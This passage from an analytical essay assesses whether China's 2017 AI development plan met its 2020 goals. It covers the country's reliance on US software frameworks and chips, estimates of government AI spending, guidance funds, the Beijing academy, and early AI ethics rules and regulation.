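One worry was software frameworks, the libraries of ready-made code that researchers use to design and train models. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch dominated. Baidu's PaddlePaddle trailed them by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. In one discussion comparing frameworks on the Chinese forum Zhihu, only PaddlePaddle's own account defended it. Hu and Soo, in *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*, describe a Shanghai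 start-up that made the usual choice of the two American frameworks.

The other worry was chips. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and most Chinese AI chips could only run models. For training, Chinese companies bought graphics processors, mainly from the American company Nvidia. SenseTime's computing centre had 14,000 of them. Some of the best-known Chinese chip start-ups also depended on American designs. DeePhi had built its processors on programmable chips from Xilinx, which bought the company in 2018, and Horizon Robotics had built its main design on Intel's programmable chips.

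Huawei was the exception. In August 2019 it launched the Ascend 910, a training chip that could do 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice MIIT's goal for 2020. It was about 80% as fast as Nvidia's A100, which came out in May 2020. The Ascend fell short of MIIT's efficiency goal, at about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, but so did the A100. Huawei later trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of these chips with its own framework, MindSpore. On paper, Huawei had come close to designing a full set of tools for training AI models.

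Huawei could not make the Ascend 910 itself, though. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured it, and in 2020 new American export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. Officials asked for the same 128 trillion operations per second again in 2021, perhaps because the industry now had to reach that speed with chips it could still get made.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee thought none of this mattered. In his book *AI Superpowers* he argued that deep learning was the big breakthrough, and that success now depended on applying it. TensorFlow was free, Nvidia was willing to sell its chips, and running on foreign hardware does not make a face recognition system less accurate. Laskai and Toner replied that AI was still advancing through a steady stream of medium-sized discoveries, which came from labs doing basic research. GPT-3 appeared six months after their article and is fairly strong evidence for their view.

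Lee's argument also assumed that China could keep buying from abroad. In April 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and a year later it restricted sales to Huawei. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned China's legislature that the AI industry could have its own "ZTE moment". Relying on foreign tools didn't make China's 2020 products any worse, so Lee is right if "in step" refers to product quality. But the plan's goals included landmark results in devices and basic software, where China was clearly behind.

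### Official claims and later progress

The Chinese government does not appear to have announced that it met the technology goal. In July 2021 the science ministry invited applications for 534 million yuan in AI research funding, and its guide for applicants still described a two-step strategy of first keeping pace and then leading, with no mention that the first step was complete. This is weak evidence, since the ministry may have reused old wording, but one might have expected it to mention a success seven months after the deadline. The Tsinghua report, published that April, placed China second.

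Chinese models have since come much closer to the world's most advanced. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed its o1 model to the public, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding. The best Chinese models have generally stayed within months of the leading American ones since then.

Chinese officials still treat chips and other core AI technology as a weakness. In 2025 MIIT ran a new contest for training chips that would reach at least 90% of the 16-bit speed of advanced foreign ones by 2027. In January 2026 eight government departments published a plan to secure a reliable supply of core AI technology, also by 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech*). The plan also aims for China to remain among the world leaders in AI, so officials now assume it is already one of them.

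None of this settles whether Chinese AI was level with the world's most advanced in 2020. DeepSeek did not exist then, and a company that catches up in 2025 may have started from well behind. The chip gap of 2025 is also a poor guide, because Huawei's best chip was probably closer to Nvidia's in early 2020, when TSMC could still make it, than it was five years later.

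## How much of the outcome was due to the plan?

The 2017 plan probably made only a modest difference to where Chinese AI stood in 2020. Companies and investors were already moving quickly into AI when the State Council published it, and they supplied most of the money afterwards. The plan had more effect on the government, as ministries redirected research programmes towards AI and local officials competed harder for AI companies.

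Even if China reached the 2020 target, it might have done so without the plan. Nobody can observe China without the plan, so evidence of the plan's effect has to come from timing and from comparisons between companies with and without state support.

### How the government carried out the plan

The science ministry, which led the work with 15 other agencies, controlled most central research funding and began by adjusting programmes it already had. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, New America, 2018) gives the example of a programme for digital medical equipment, which allocated more than $100 million to devices that use AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, picked 14 AI projects to support in 2018. Six of them involved speech, face recognition or computer vision, where the plan's drafters thought China already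 led the world.

In November 2017 the science ministry also named a "national team" of four companies: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. By August 2019 the team had 15 members. Each company had to open its tools and data to smaller firms, and in return officials gave it access to resources such as roads for testing or public medical records. The first four projects were already under way, and Triolo and Goodrich thought officials were keen to take credit for them. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) concludes that companies would probably have built such platforms without central planning. But only the state could open up public hospitals and courts, so that access was probably the scheme's main contribution.

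Four central agencies launched the AI Industry Alliance in October 2017 to bring companies, universities and local governments together. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 567 listed members, of which 511 were companies. State-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the top-tier seats. The alliance also ran contests that awarded funding. The start-up iDeepWise won one in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund.

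Sums like that can decide whether a start-up survives, but the members' products suggest they were mostly following the market. Among the 158 members that worked only on AI, the largest group (29%) sold business services such as AI-enabled marketing, which was not one of MIIT's priorities. Only 2% made general-purpose AI tools, one of the weaknesses the plan was meant to fix. Luong and Arnold call the effect of such alliances on Chinese AI "uncertain".

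The largest sums on paper were in guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. A government agency puts in some public money, asks companies and private investors for much more, and buys stakes in businesses. Officials had set up 1,741 of these funds by early 2020 (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, 2021). By 2022 the funds had a combined target of $1.86 trillion but had raised only about half, according to CSET.

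The 2017 plan did not create China's system of government venture capital funds. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates the system's rapid growth to 2014 and traces that growth to a reform of China's budget law. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) credits the plan with directing the existing funds toward AI.

### The Beijing cluster

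Beijing is a good example of a city putting the plan into practice. In November 2018 the science ministry and the city government announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with backing from Tsinghua and Peking universities, Baidu, ByteDance and others. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), the academy intended to fund 300 leading researchers over three years, who could work on anything except topics on an unpublished list. Only four of the first 65 researchers worked in the private sector. Beijing also got the country's first AI pilot zone. Shanghai got one in May 2019, and the government planned another 18 by 2023.

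DigiChina thought it would be hard to tell whether the Zhiyuan plan had worked, because it had no stated goals. At least one result is now known, since the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped Tsinghua build CPM and then produced Wu Dao 2.0. The academy is the best example of an institution that grew out of the 2017 national plan and did work that the rest of the field noticed.

Beijing was an unusually easy place to succeed in AI. It already had more than ten national laboratories working on AI and 160 of the country's 400 AI start-ups, by Triolo and Goodrich's count. Without the plan, some of the same people would probably still have been building language models at Tsinghua, perhaps a little later and with less computing power.

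### What the government spent

In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often took this to be the Chinese government's research budget, although Jamieson had not said that.

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) used Chinese budget documents to estimate public spending on AI R&D in 2018. They took the finance ministry's totals, which include local government spending, and estimated the share of each type of research that went to AI.

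| Type of research | Total, 2018 (billion yuan) | Share for AI | AI spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Civilian, applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | – | – | 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

The estimate for basic research is based on a search of grants from China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning". The estimate for applied research is based on funding calls that described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 of these clearly involved AI, or 85 if you include anything "smart", autonomous or robotic. The defence figure is little more than a guess. It is based on 308.8 billion yuan of science spending that the ministry did not itemise, and on the assumptions that all of it could have been military and that about 60% went on research.

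Acharya and Arnold had "low to moderate confidence" that the total was a few billion dollars, and more confidence that it was not tens of billions. Even $20 billion would have been more than a fifth of all government research spending, civilian and military.

One estimate put China's spending on the same order of magnitude as what the American government planned to spend in 2020, nearly $1 billion on civilian research and about $4 billion on defence. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the American figures leave out state governments. The South China Morning Post reported that a later CSET study found the Chinese military might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more.

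The civilian estimate may well be too high. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), written for a US research institute, checked several of the same programmes using the US government's narrower definition of AI. It found that AI made up 0.7% of the main applied research programme, compared with Acharya and Arnold's 3 to 13%. If 0.7% held for all applied research, the 11 to 37 billion yuan in the table would fall to 2.6 billion. However, Colvin and colleagues warn against scaling up in this way and doubt that anyone can make a credible national estimate from public data.

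Guidance fund investment is additional to this, because the funds buy stakes in companies and mostly do not pay for research. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds that might invest in AI, which together aimed to raise $628 billion. They assumed that the funds had raised a third of that, invested a fifth of their capital each year, and put 6 to 20% of that investment into AI. This gives an estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion invested in AI in 2018, though they suspected that the real figure was lower.

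According to a figure Zeng cites, Chinese AI companies raised 148.5 billion yuan from investors in 2018, roughly three to eleven times the government's estimated research spending. Some of that money came from guidance funds, and companies spent much of it on things other than research. Even so, public money seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the industry's growth.

### Direction, signal or slogan

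Singer and Sheehan think a government plan can matter without much money behind it if it changes what other people do, and they call this plan a "catalyzing force". They point out that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%.

The 48% is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all of 2017, and the plan came out on 20 July. Triolo and Goodrich report that the number of deals was already rising quickly early that year. Google's AlphaGo program had also beaten Ke Jie, the Chinese Go champion, in May, which is an obvious alternative explanation for the investment. Triolo and Goodrich conclude that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. They rank the big internet companies' hopes of making money from their data first among the drivers of the investment.

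Later events also fit their account. Funding for Chinese AI companies fell by 35% in 2019, to 96.7 billion yuan, while the plan was in force and local governments were offering subsidies. The fall might have been worse without the plan, but official support was not enough to prevent it. Many of the investors were also foreign. Americans took part in deals worth 37% of all the money that Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2021, according to a CSET report covered by the South China Morning Post. They had no duty to carry out a State Council notice, though some may have taken it as a sign that AI companies in China would get official help.

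Zeng calls the plan a loose slogan that provinces and companies used for their own ends. Fourteen provinces announced a total of 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan existed, and all fourteen issued more afterwards. Often they relabelled what they already had. In Zeng's account, the State Council turned a local movement into a national one.

The order of the provincial and national plans is less clear than Zeng suggests. One of his examples is Guangdong's plan for "intelligent manufacturing", which is AI only in a broad sense. The State Council also issued two national plans in 2015, Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, that covered smart manufacturing and AI applications. Some of the early provincial plans may have been responses to those. That would make Beijing more influential than Zeng allows, but it would not be evidence that the 2017 plan had much effect.

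Zeng is more convincing on the lack of coordination. Eleven provinces set 2020 targets for their core AI industries. These added up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target, so evidently nobody had divided the national target among the provinces. Shanghai alone aimed for 100 billion. Sichuan aimed for 50 billion, the same as Beijing, even though Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI companies, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

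Such targets also rewarded anyone who could make an industry look bigger. Zeng quotes a Deloitte report's claim that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to get subsidies. That range is not a measurement, but companies did have an incentive to exaggerate. The plan may therefore have increased the reported size of the AI industry more than the amount of AI that companies sold.

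Chinese experts valued the government's support. DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019) reports that in May 2019 the computer scientist Gao Wen listed it first among China's four advantages in AI. But Gao was not a neutral judge, because he sat on the plan's advisory committee.

### Companies with and without state money

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) has the best comparison of Chinese AI companies backed by government venture funds with those backed by private funds. The government funds spread their investments more widely across the country and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, for example because they had produced less software. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen.

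Private funds also tended to invest after government funds did. Of the AI companies that had both kinds of investor, 71% got the government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford University. Private investors who knew little about a start-up in an inland city may have taken an investment by its local government as a sign that it was worth considering.

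This is real evidence that state money had some effect, but it leaves several questions unanswered. A company that starts small can grow quickly in percentage terms without achieving much. The 71% figure excludes companies that got government money but never attracted a private investor. According to the Stanford summary, it is unclear whether the gains justified the cost. Government venture funds were also active long before July 2017, so their results can't all be attributed to the plan. The pilot zones would allow a more direct test, because they opened in different cities at different times.

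### Ethical norms and rules

The plan's goals for 2020 also included the first ethical norms and rules. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy released the Beijing AI Principles, which cover the research, use and governance of AI. DigiChina describes them as among the first guidelines from a Chinese government-backed organisation to address privacy, freedom and rights. An expert committee under the science ministry published its own eight principles in June. The plan contributed more to these documents than to most of the 2020 results, since the ministry was in charge of the plan and had helped to found the academy. But governments and companies around the world were writing AI principles in 2019, so China would probably have produced some without the plan.

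There were fewer binding rules. In November 2019 three agencies told online audio and video services to label any content they faked with AI. The first national regulations devoted to AI came after the 2020 deadline, in the two years before mid-2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). They covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

Karman Lucero, writing for DigiChina in January 2020, blamed the planning itself for China's shortage of AI laws. China had no national law on the safety of self-driving cars and few local rules, while 40 American states had passed legislation or issued executive orders. Medical apps were largely unregulated. Lucero argued that the plan had made AI a matter of Communist Party prestige just as the party was tightening its control over officials, courts and civic groups. Officials had reason to avoid trying new AI rules, because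 a failed rule would be a political mistake. Lucero acknowledged that nobody knew for certain why there were so few laws.

Singer and Sheehan explain the same gap differently. They think the government kept regulation light on purpose because it believed China was behind and did not want to slow its companies down. Later events fit this explanation better. The party's control kept tightening after 2020, which on Lucero's argument should have made new rules even rarer. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, introduced two sets of national AI rules by January 2023. But Lucero's complaint that Chinese technology law was full of politically correct language that nobody could apply does fit the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which tell platforms to "actively transmit positive energy".
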